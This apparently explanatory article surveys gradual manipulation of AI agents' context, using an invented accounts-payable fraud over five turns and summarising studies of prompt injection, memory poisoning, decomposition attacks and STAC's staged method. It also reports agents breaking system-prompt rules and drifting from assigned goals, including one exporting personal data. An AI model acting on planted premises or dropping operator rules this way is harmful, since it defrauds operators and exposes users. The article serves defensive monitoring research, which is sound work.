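# Detecting gradual manipulation of an AI agent's context before it takes a harmful action

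## How an agent's context builds up and how it can be manipulated

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop until it has completed a task. The tools are software functions that can, for example, search a mailbox, run a command or send a payment. Between tool calls, the model stays the same but its context changes. The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls, documents, and notes from previous sessions. Anyone who can add to that text has some influence over what the agent does.

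In gradual context manipulation, someone deliberately steers an agent by influencing its context in small steps. Each step looks acceptable, but together they lead the agent to an action it might well have refused if asked directly. To catch this before the agent acts, developers add a monitor, a separate check that reads the agent's trajectory (the ordered record of what it received, wrote and did) or the model's internal state, and raises an alarm if it detects manipulation.

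### The agent loop

Suppose a company lets its accounts-payable agent read email, change a supplier's bank details and pay invoices. A clerk asks the agent whether a certain invoice is due.

The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, first assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt starts with a system message, definitions of the available tools and the developer's instructions. The harness then adds the permissions, any standing instructions from the user's own files, a description of the working environment and, last, the request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have.

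The model turns this text into tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and generates new tokens from them. It outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which contains the tool's name and arguments. The harness, not the model, runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. In the invented case, the model outputs a request for a mailbox search, and the harness runs it and adds the text of the supplier's emails to the prompt that contains the company's payment rules. The model then processes the whole prompt and outputs either an answer to the clerk or a request for another tool call.

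*AgentSys* (2026) puts the loop into symbols. Slightly simplified, the model picks action $a_k$ on the basis of the context $c_{k-1}$, and the context then grows:

$$c_k = c_{k-1} \oplus (r_k, a_k, y_k)$$

Here $r_k$ is the reasoning the model wrote before acting, $y_k$ is the result the tool returned, and $\oplus$ means "append". Each new piece of context, such as a user turn, a tool result or a retrieved note, is a context segment.

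It follows from the formula that a sentence that entered the context at step 2 is still an input at step 40. This includes the agent's own words. If it wrote at step 3 that an exception to some rule was acceptable, that statement is in the context at step 5, next to the rule. Every model's context window, the maximum number of tokens per query, limits this growth, and an agent can reach that limit because it may make hundreds of tool calls for one request. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it.

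### Why instructions and data mix

Older software faced a similar problem in SQL injection, which programmers have largely solved. An attacker types a database command into a form field that expects, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the field's content as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models cannot be given such a guarantee. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation treats an instruction differently from a piece of data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the computer security term "confused deputy", which means a program with high privileges that someone with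 lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf.

Developers train models on role labels to supply the missing boundary, which helps but does not guarantee that a model will follow the system role. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, conclude that models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its label. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 models conflicting instructions from five sources (operator, configuration file, user, tool result, saved note) and kept the wording fixed while they changed how each instruction arrived. In every Qwen model they tested, an operator's policy at the start of the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the policy won most of its conflicts when the model acted on it. Anyone can download the models in this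 study, and the largest has 122 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current ways of separating instructions from data as "best-effort heuristics", and adds that even perfect separation would not keep false data out of the arguments of a tool call. For example, an agent could copy a wrong account number from an email into a payment without following any instruction in the email. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a related problem, judgment manipulation, in which slanted material that contains no instructions shifts the agent's decision. Gradual manipulation can rely heavily on such material, so a detector that only looks for injected instructions will miss part of it.

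### Four entry points

The most direct way into the context is through the user's messages. The person typing may be an outsider with a stolen account or an employee with a valid one.

An attacker with no access to the agent can still manipulate it through the material it reads, such as web pages, emails, shared documents, and tool output. Hiding instructions in this material is called indirect prompt injection. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve the application. A gradual attack doesn't need an explicit instruction. *AgentLAB* (2026), a set of tests for attacks on long tasks, includes an attack on an agent that has to buy cheaply from an online shop. The attacker controls the product descriptions and search snippets, which emphasize quality and premium features on page after page. The test measures how far the agent's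 purchases move away from frugality.

Stored memory is the third entry point. Many agents save notes and retrieve them in later sessions. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false facts or instructions among those notes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that the missing boundary matters here too, because a model may treat a passage in an outside document as a valid command to write something to memory.

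Other agents are the fourth source of context. When several agents share a job, one agent's output, including any errors, becomes context for the next. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model takes over a task halfway and receives a history in which a weaker model has already strayed from its goal. OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes separate entries for poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents in its first list of risks for AI agents, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

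A real attack can use more than one of these. It can also target the human who is supposed to check the agent's actions. The Google DeepMind taxonomy summarised in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* includes misleading summaries and approval fatigue as ways to do this.

### Harm spread over several turns

In the invented example of the accounts-payable agent, company policy requires a call-back check. Before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, an employee must phone the supplier on a known number to confirm the change. Someone with access to the chat wants to redirect a payment and works toward this over five turns.

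On turn 1 the person asks about a supplier's payment terms, and the agent looks them up. On turn 2 the person mentions a temporary treasury procedure for urgent invoices. On turn 3 they get the agent to agree that, under this procedure, urgent invoices may skip the call-back check. On turn 4 they suggest saving that as a note, for consistency, and the agent saves it. On turn 5 they say the supplier has new bank details and an urgent invoice outstanding, and ask the agent to change the details and pay.

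Turn 5 would look suspicious to an agent that had seen only the original policy, but by then the context also contains a description of an exception, the agent's agreement to it and a saved note that records it as procedure. All three depend on one unverified claim from turn 2, and nothing in the text shows that they share a source.

Crescendo, an early multi-turn attack that made this pattern widely known, leads a chat model from innocuous questions to harmful output by building on the context of the conversation. Zhang, Wei and colleagues explain in *MT-JailBench* (2026) that many safeguards work best when the harmful intent is explicit and sits in a single turn. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues argue in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) that this is because most defences were developed and tested on isolated prompts and assume that the warning sign will appear within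 a single prompt.

Suppose a filter gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. If the five turns score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4, the filter blocks none of them. Their total of 1.4 looks more alarming, but a harmless conversation of fourteen messages at 0.1 each has the same total. A monitor therefore needs to use the conversation's history without mistaking ordinary length for danger.

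Checking actions one at a time has the same problem. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into steps that each look permissible, for instance by having the agent collect information first and use it for harm later. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to detect this pattern in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*. The accounts-payable agent's job is to change bank details and pay invoices, so neither tool call is unusual for it.

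In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) report that one of them wrote a plausible innocent scenario for each of the 45 attack tasks in two well-known test suites for agents. For example, changing the recipient of a recurring payment is an attack task in one suite, but a tenant would make the same change when the landlord switches banks. The scenarios show that an action's content is not enough to establish whether it is an attack. One also needs to know who asked for it, for what task, and on what information. The content is still useful evidence, because an innocent explanation that can be imagined may be unlikely.

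### Drift that nobody intends

The invented agent could reach turn 5 without an attacker. A hurried clerk who half remembers a treasury memo could describe it wrongly and, in good faith, ask the agent to note it down. The resulting text could be almost identical to an attacker's. The term context drift covers both cases. It means a gradual change in the context that moves the agent's behaviour away from its original task or limits, whether or not anyone intends it. An agent can also exceed its permitted data, tools, scope or time without any misleading input, which *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls authorization drift.

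Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, sort requests by intent. Apart from legitimate use, they distinguish innocent requests outside the agent's job, deliberate attempts to repurpose the agent without attacking anything, and requests with an explicit attack objective. For the accounts-payable agent, these might be a question about holiday allowance, an attempt to use it as a free coding assistant, and the attempt to redirect a payment. They say an agent has drifted only once its own behaviour (an answer, a tool call or a change to memory) violates the purpose and limits set for it, so a malicious request that the agent refuses counts as an attempt but not as drift.

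Under this definition, the drift in the example starts at turn 3 if the company's rules forbid the agent to waive the call-back check, because agreeing to the exception already violates them. If the rules only forbid changing bank details without the check, the first violation comes at turn 5, when the money is about to leave. How early drift can be identified therefore depends partly on how fully the operator has written down the agent's limits.

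A monitor usually cannot tell whether someone misled the agent deliberately or the agent misunderstood. The difference matters little in the moment, because the payment goes to the wrong account either way. It matters afterwards, because an attack calls for tracing the source and closing it off, while a misunderstanding calls for clearer instructions.

### How researchers measure detection

Suppose a test contains 20 harmful trajectories and 100 harmless ones, and a monitor flags 15 of the harmful and 5 of the harmless. Its catch rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and its false-alarm rate is 5 out of 100, or 5%. Both rates depend on the threshold at which the monitor raises its alarm, and lowering that threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

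AUROC measures how well a monitor's scores separate harmful trajectories from harmless ones, independently of any threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful trajectory scores higher than a random harmless one. If harmful trajectories score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful trajectory scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform badly if its threshold is poorly chosen. In this example, a threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three harmful trajectories with no false alarms, while 0.35 catches all three but also flags one harmless trajectory.

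Attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. If 12 of 20 attacks end in a payment to the wrong account, the rate is 60%. The figure depends on what counts as success, such as whether to include an attack in which the agent changed the bank details but never paid. It also depends on how hard the attacker is allowed to try. Zhang and colleagues warn that comparisons between attacks are misleading when the number of turns, the number of retries or the judge differs. For example, an attack with a 30% chance of success on a single attempt has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

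Of these figures, only the last, attack success rate, reflects whether the alarm came early enough, and only if the alarm stops the agent. Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the harmful action. In the invented case, an alarm on turn 3 has a lead time of two turns, because the bank details change on turn 5. A monitor that flags every such session one step after the payment would have a catch rate of 100% but would not change the attack success rate. Sheta and colleagues note that timing matters more with agents than with chatbots, because a single response can set off irreversible actions.

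## How persuasion and accumulated text change what an agent does

Researchers test whether a build-up like the one in the accounts-payable case makes a bad action more likely by giving a model the same decision with and without the accumulated text and comparing what it does. In these experiments, accumulated text often changes the model's choices. The size of the change varies widely between models and depends on which baseline the researchers choose.

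### The same decision before and after

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how a model responds before and after its context fills with new text. The model first answers a question or carries out a task that involves a choice. It then does something else that fills its context, such as debating or reading. Finally, it gets the original question or task again, with the new text still in its context.

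They use "belief" for whatever view a model's answers or actions express, and leave open what goes on inside the model. Let $x$ be the question or task, $y$ a stated answer, $a$ an action and $c$ the accumulated context. A belief shift is then a change in either of two probability distributions:

$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \to p(y \mid x, c) \qquad\qquad p(a \mid x, \varnothing) \to p(a \mid x, c)$$

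Here $\varnothing$ is an empty context, and $p(a \mid x, c)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ given task $x$ and context $c$. In the invented case, $x$ is the request to change the bank details and pay, and $c$ is the four turns before it. If the agent would pay in 5% of fresh sessions but in 40% of sessions that begin with those four turns, the turns have raised the probability of payment by 35 percentage points.

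The experiment fills the context in four ways. In the debate condition, two models from different developers argue opposite sides of a question. In the persuasion condition, one model spends ten rounds trying to change the other's position with one technique: facts, shared values, social norms, empathy, or the endorsement of respected people. Both conditions use 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which the researchers chose because one model would answer them and the other would refuse. One safety query asks for a guide to giving presents to public officials under an imaginary law that permits it.

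In the reading condition, the model reads up to 80,000 words by political or historical figures. In the research condition, it searches the web for material on the same works and takes notes. The before-and-after questions here come from 51 survey topics, such as gun control and immigration.

The researchers measured behaviour in two ways. In some tasks, the model describes what it would decide, for instance as a city official ruling on a street performance that lacks permits. In others, it calls mock tools, for instance to approve or deny an applicant with missing documents at a border checkpoint. A second model then judges which side of the issue the decision supports.

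The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's stated belief changed, then the percentage in which its behaviour changed. The persuasion figures are for the technique of presenting facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
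| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The four models tested in all conditions shifted more when another model argued with them than when they read. After debate, GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%. After reading, Grok 4 changed its stated belief in 27.2% of cases and its behaviour in 23.3%. However, the debates were about moral and safety questions and the reading was about politics, so the difference in topic may explain part of the gap.

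The two figures in a cell often differ, and either can be larger. After debate, Claude 4 Sonnet's behaviour changed much more often than its stated belief. GPT-5's stated beliefs barely changed after it did research, but its behaviour changed in about one case in ten. A monitor that checked only an agent's stated beliefs would miss these changes in behaviour.

Stated beliefs and behaviour also change at different speeds. Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Most of the change in stated belief came in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. An agent may therefore become more likely to act differently even after its stated beliefs have settled. These results are averages over many conversations, so they don't establish that both changes occur in the same conversations, which would have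 to be true for an early change in belief to serve as a warning of a later change in behaviour.

The researchers also looked for the part of the reading material that caused the shift. For each survey topic, they replaced up to 200 of the sentences closest to it in meaning with a placeholder. Grok 4 had shifted in 90% of cases after reading the full conservative texts, and it still shifted in 83% to 90% with those sentences replaced. They think the general framing of a long text matters more than its statements on the topic. They acknowledge that their method for finding related sentences is crude, so some relevant content may have survived. If they are right, a filter that searches each context segment for an offending sentence could miss a text that changes the agent's choices.

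The main results lack a control in which the model answers the same question again without the added text. Models often give different answers to the same question, so ordinary variation could account for some of the smaller figures in the table.

### Persuasion on an unrelated subject

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) ran a study with controls to test whether persuading an agent on one subject affects its work on another, an effect they call persuasion propagation. In one of their examples, an agent is given an argument against climate geoengineering and is then asked to research ways to quit smoking.

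One group of agents starts the task with no earlier conversation, a second has a neutral chat first, and a third has a persuasive chat with the same number of turns. The persuasive chat contains one sentence arguing against the agent's initial position. In both chats, the agent then says whether it agrees with the position presented, restates it in its own words and names a consideration it would apply if the topic came up again, before starting web research or a coding problem.

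The researchers checked that the arguments were unrelated to the tasks by using a model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. The average similarity between argument and task was 0.023, compared with 0.110 for tasks they had chosen as related to the arguments.

Compared with agents that had the neutral chat, agents that had the persuasive one took 56% longer over web research and visited 16.3% more domains. These percentages look different next to the results for agents with no earlier chat at all:

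| Average per run | No chat | Neutral chat | Persuasive chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research time (seconds) | 83.1 | 61.5 | 95.9 |
| Domains visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Coding time (seconds) | 21.4 | 51.0 | 25.2 |
| Average size of a code revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

In every row, the results with no chat are closer to those with the persuasive chat than to those with the neutral chat. Compared with no chat, the persuasive chat lengthened web research by about 15% and made no clear difference to the number of domains. Most of the 56% difference arises because the neutral chat made the agents quicker.

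Jeong and colleagues acknowledge this pattern. They prefer the neutral chat as the comparison because it holds the structure of the conversation constant, which is reasonable for separating the effect of persuasion from the effect of having talked at all. But the result then shows only that persuasive and neutral chats affect later work differently. It does not show that persuasion pushes an agent 56% away from its normal behaviour.

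Whether the persuasion works also seems to matter little. The agent adopted the new position and kept it in 491 of the 750 persuasive web runs. Those runs lasted 94.8 seconds on average and the rest lasted 97.9, with about three searches per run in both groups. The researchers also tested whether the most persuadable agents changed their working behaviour the most. They measured susceptibility as the share of trials in which a change of position survived eight unrelated questions and answers, for each combination of persuasion tactic and persona (a short description of the agent's style in its system prompt). Susceptibility did not reliably predict the size of the effect on any measure of web research or coding. An operator therefore couldn't use a persuasion test to identify which agents an earlier conversation is likely to affect.

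The main runs used gpt-4.1-nano, a small model, on five web tasks and five coding problems. Larger models may change their positions less readily. The small models often changed theirs even without persuasion. Gpt-4.1-nano made a lasting change in 52% of trials with no persuasion tactic and in 63% to 69% with one. Llama-3.1-8b did so in 87% of trials without a tactic and in fewer with any of the five. Testing these models only before and after persuasion would have wrongly attributed much of this change to the persuasion. The results of Geng and colleagues lack a no-tactic control, although their models are much larger.

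### Losing an assigned goal

In the accounts-payable case, the agent stops following the company's rule, and its own opinions have little to do with it. Studies of goal drift are closer to that situation, because researchers give an agent a goal or rule in its system prompt and then expose it to material that pushes against that goal or rule.

Menon and colleagues used a stock-trading simulation from an earlier study by Arike and colleagues, who had found that several models drifted in it, mainly because they continued patterns already in their context. The system prompt tells the agent to maximise profit, while news items and messages from stakeholders urge it to invest in companies with low emissions. At each step $t$, drift depends on how the agent has divided its budget $B$ between stocks that fit the goal and stocks that don't:

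$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

When an agent has invested its whole budget, its score is the share in the wrong stocks. For example, an agent with 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3.

During 30 steps of direct pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while all the newer models showed little or no drift. The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, to continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the right goal, maximising profit. Several others recognised that goal but didn't fully return to it. In a related test, such models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks already in the portfolio. A model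 can therefore identify the right goal in its reasoning without fully acting on it, so a log of that reasoning can't prove that its actions are right.

A model's own history can have the same effect as another model's. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers usually switched to the new goal.

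These results suggest that precedent can sway an agent that resists argument. In the invented case, the agent's agreement on turn 3 is such a precedent. However, some of the measured drift may have come from an unclear instruction. GPT-5-mini's drift disappeared when the researchers stated explicitly that the goal applied to the whole budget, including stocks the agent already held.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether comments in the files a coding agent works on can pressure it into breaking a rule in its system prompt. The rule favours one value over another, such as speed over security, and the comments argue for the opposite. They range from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about a regulatory investigation. The agent gets 12 requests in one session. The researchers ran each setting ten times and checked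 automatically whether the agent's code followed the rule.

In one setting, the rule required the agent to rely on a stored login check for payment functions, while the comments argued for checking again each time. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at the start but broke it in every run by the ninth request. The requests came in random order, so the increase in violations can't be due to harder requests at the end. In another setting, the rule required the agent to pass on user records without anonymising them. GPT-5 mini never broke this rule without comments but nearly always did with them.

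The drift was mostly towards security and privacy. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up rules that conflicted with these values, but mostly kept rules that protected them, even when the comments argued against those rules. Grok Code Fast 1, however, exported names, email addresses and phone numbers in some runs, although its system prompt required anonymised records with no exceptions. It cited the comments about preserving data as its reason.

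A rise in violations does not prove manipulation, because violations sometimes rose without any comments. This happened with GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 when the rule was to write test passwords into the code. A second model reviewed those changes and did not find deliberate violations, and Saebo and colleagues suspect that the agents were failing to follow a long instruction.

All the models in the experiments described so far date from 2025 or earlier. The percentages may not carry over to models released in 2026, since the newer models in the trading simulation resisted pressure that moved GPT-4o-mini. But the problem may still exist, because several of the models that resisted direct pressure in that simulation still drifted when given a bad history.

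### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift usually settles at a certain level and that simple reminders can lower it. The rising violations of GPT-5 mini therefore may not mean that an agent gets steadily worse for as long as a session lasts.

They measure drift by comparing the model under test with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which receives the original goal and the whole conversation. At each turn $t$, both models assign probabilities to possible next tokens. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the test model's probabilities $q_t$ and the reference model's $p_t$:

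$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \parallel p_t) = \sum_y q_t(y) \log \frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly and grows the more they disagree. For example, if the test model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37.

A recurrence formula then describes how drift changes from one turn to the next:

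$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

The term $g_t(D_t)$ is the systematic change in drift from imperfect memory of the conversation, $\eta_t$ is random variation within fixed limits, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. Drift levels off if $g_t$ is positive when drift is low and negative when it is high. In an invented example with $g_t(D_t) = 0.5 \times (6 - D_t)$ and no random variation, drift that starts at 2 rises to 4, 5 and 5.5 over the next three turns and approaches 6. With a correction of 0.5 on every turn, it approaches 5 instead.

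In one of the two test tasks, a model rewrites a passage over eight turns as three formal bullet points while the user keeps asking for something more conversational. The other task uses τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. In both, the models' divergence from GPT-4.1 fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the customer-service conversations, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judge model's ratings of how well the responses fitted the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

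The evidence that drift didn't grow is better than the evidence that something pulls it back. To detect a pull, Dongre and colleagues checked whether drift tends to fall after a turn where it is high. It does, but random fluctuation around a fixed average would produce the same pattern, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. In a plot of the change in drift against its current level, such fluctuation gives a slope of about −1, and five of the six slopes they estimated lie between −0.96 and −1.43. Although they describe reminders as lowering the level at which drift settles, their estimate of that level for the largest model tested, Llama 3.1 70B, rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

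The tasks also leave out most of what matters in gradual manipulation, including an attacker who adapts to the agent's replies and an action with serious consequences. In the customer-service conversations, the models under test played the customer, so the researchers measured drift in the customer rather than in the agent that called the tools. The reference model, GPT-4.1, reads the same conversation as the test model, so measured drift would stay low if a false claim misled both in the same way.

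A stable level isn't necessarily a safe one. GPT-5 mini's violations in the coding experiment leveled off at 100%, and in the accounts-payable case a single wrong payment is enough to cause harm.

Reminders are easy to add and make sense when an agent has lost sight of its instructions, but the false treasury procedure is presented as an exception to those instructions. A reminder at turn 5 would put the call-back rule next to that exception, and the agent would still have to decide which one applied. In *IACM-RL*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and train agents to keep a short record of the user's current goal, with outdated details marked as such. They report fewer endless loops and fewer errors from outdated information. However, the users in their study change their minds but do not try to deceive the agent, and an agent that updates its own record could record a false procedure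 as readily as a real one.

### Whether the shifts are harmful

These experiments give good evidence that context can change what models do, but few of the changes they measured would hurt anyone. An agent that spends half a minute longer on web research does no damage, though its report may be slightly worse. In the trading simulation, the misbehaviour is buying stocks with lower emissions. Menon and colleagues also built a hospital simulation in which the assigned goal is to put insured patients first, so an agent that treats the sickest patients first counts as drifting. Most of the violations in the coding experiment made the code more secure or protected users' privacy. The clearest exception is Grok Code Fast 1, which exported personal data in a test codebase.

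The safety queries in the debate experiment come closer to real harm, because a shift there can mean answering a request the model had refused. But the overall percentages combine these queries with moral dilemmas and include changes in either direction. Geng and colleagues note that Claude 4 Sonnet often refused the safety queries and tended to convince the other model that the queries might be harmful, so part of GPT-5's large shift may have been towards caution.

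An attacker could still exploit a tendency that is harmless or even desirable in these tests. Saebo and colleagues point out that someone with access to a codebase could invent a security problem to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions. Similarly, in the accounts-payable case, an attacker could present the fraudulent change as a precaution by claiming that the supplier's old account had been compromised. That might sway a model that gives great weight to security more than an appeal to convenience would.

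A neutral chat shortened an agent's later web research by about a quarter and more than doubled its coding time. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever an agent departed from its usual pace would therefore raise false alarms after harmless conversations.

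## How a drifted context leads to a harmful tool call

Misleading text does damage only when the agent acts on it. In the accounts-payable case, the two tool calls on turn 5 do the damage. They would be routine except for the new account number and the missing call-back.

A drifted context can lead to a harmful tool call in several ways. The agent may treat a false premise as authority to act, or its own earlier agreement as permission to ignore a limit. It may carry out a series of steps that look harmless but add up to damage. To complete its task, it may also use access that nobody gave it, and this can happen without an attacker.

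### A false premise accepted as authority

If the temporary treasury procedure from turn 2 existed, paying without a call-back would be correct. Every step of the agent's reasoning from that premise to the payment can therefore be valid, and a monitor that checked only for faulty reasoning would find none. The agent's error is accepting the procedure from someone who has no authority to change company policy.

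A bare claim of authority rarely seems to be enough to move money. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make payments, tested such claims with only the model to prevent a transfer. At levels 2 to 4, they led to an unpermitted transfer in 5 of 18,885 single-turn attempts and 13 of 17,666 multi-turn attempts, both below 0.1%. Spreading the attack over several turns made a large difference only for forged receipts, which led to a transfer in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts (about 5%). The forged-receipt successes came from one cluster of sessions.

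An agent may believe a forged record more readily than an assertion. In the accounts-payable case, the attacker gets such a record on turn 4, when the agent saves the false exception as a note. The two techniques probably differ in other ways too, so the figures are only weak evidence for this explanation.

The agent's instructions can matter more than the attacker's story. At level 5 of *APort Vault*, the prompt tells the model to call the tool, and 51.6% of the 3,408 multi-turn outcomes were transfers on the first turn, before any gradual persuasion could happen.

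An agent may defer more to a document than to a stranger in a chat. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks the agent to read a previous administrator's handbook and remember its conventions, some of which an attacker has planted. All eleven agents tested saved the conventions and later followed them by copying credentials into a guide for a new employee. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so its 100% attack success rate is not typical of their results.

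### A limit relaxed by earlier agreement

Once the accounts-payable agent has agreed to the exception, the attacker only has to present an invoice that fits it. Menon and colleagues' trading simulation suggested that a precedent like this can sway an agent that resists argument.

The agreement doesn't even have to be real. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, tested agents on conversations in which the earlier cooperation was invented. Their method, Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, has four stages:

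1. A model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last one is harmful.
2. Another model runs each call in the test environment and repairs any that fail.
3. A third model writes ordinary-looking user messages that would lead to every call except the last. Together with the calls and their results, these form a history in which the agent appears to have cooperated.
4. The agent under test receives this history, and a planner model has up to three turns to get it to make the last call. The planner adapts each message to the agent's replies.

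In one example, the agent's history includes compressing an important document into an archive and then deleting the original as a duplicate. The planner's next instruction is to free up disk space by deleting all archives. Deleting old archives is routine, but here it destroys the only copy of the document.

Li, He and colleagues built 483 cases in settings such as banking, travel and office work. A judge model rated how close the agent came to the harmful call. Across eight agents, the attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, and the rate exceeded 90% for all but one agent.

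That figure combines the effects of the invented history, the adapted requests and the three attempts, so we can't tell from it how much the apparent earlier cooperation contributed. The attacker also knows every tool and all the data in the environment. An employee might have that knowledge, but an outsider usually wouldn't, and the researchers report that attackers without it succeeded substantially less often.

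The paper defends the invented history as realistic because someone could take over an account, tamper with a session or use an agent framework that accepts old message logs as context. In the accounts-payable case, the agent's context could therefore show it agreeing to skip the call-back when it never did. A monitor reading the same context would have no reason to doubt that agreement unless it could compare the text with a separate record of the session.

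*Helpful to a Fault* describes a related method that doesn't rely on an invented history. An automated attacker adopts an innocent persona, follows a step-by-step plan for an illegal task and adapts its follow-up questions to what the agent does. Agents completed substantially more of the illegal tasks this way than when given a single prompt. The study also models the time until the agent first complies as a random variable, which allows estimates of how an attacker's chances grow as a conversation continues.

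### Harmless steps that add up

An attacker could redirect a supplier's payment by splitting the task into two requests, which is called a decomposition attack. On Monday they might ask the agent to correct a mistyped account number for the supplier, giving their own number as the correction, and on Thursday ask it to pay all invoices that are due. Neither message contains an argument or a suspicious instruction.

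*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much spreading a harmful task over a conversation helps an attacker. Its benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, starts from 365 harmful single-message tasks, most taken from earlier benchmarks. The tasks involve files, web browsing, databases, a command line or the note-taking application Notion. A model rewrote each task as a conversation of two to seven turns (3.19 on average) with the same harmful goal.

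About 70% of the rewritten tasks add indirection. For instance, the user gives a destructive command a harmless name on one turn and uses that name later. The rest split the task into subtasks. Every turn advances the attack. Because the turns form one conversation, the agent presumably has the earlier ones in its context. An attack succeeds if a judge model classifies the trajectory as completing the harmful task. The judge's classifications matched those of human reviewers in 93.5% of the cases the reviewers checked.

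Splitting the tasks across multiple turns raised attack success by an average of 16 percentage points across six models, with increases ranging from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model can be unsafe even if its increase is small. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 88.6% of the multi-turn tasks, which implies that it already completed about 80% when asked outright, so splitting them could add little. GPT-5.2 had a larger increase, from about 37% to 51%, but completed far fewer of the tasks.

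The researchers also lengthened the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 70 of the tasks. One version split the harmful task into smaller steps, and the other inserted simple, unrelated tasks between the original turns. The attacks succeeded more often as the number of turns grew in both versions, though splitting the task worked better. Because the unrelated tasks don't contribute to the harm, length alone may make an agent less likely to connect the steps. In the accounts-payable case, an attacker could ask a dozen genuine questions about invoices between the false exception and the payment. A monitor that read only the last few turns would then miss the exception.

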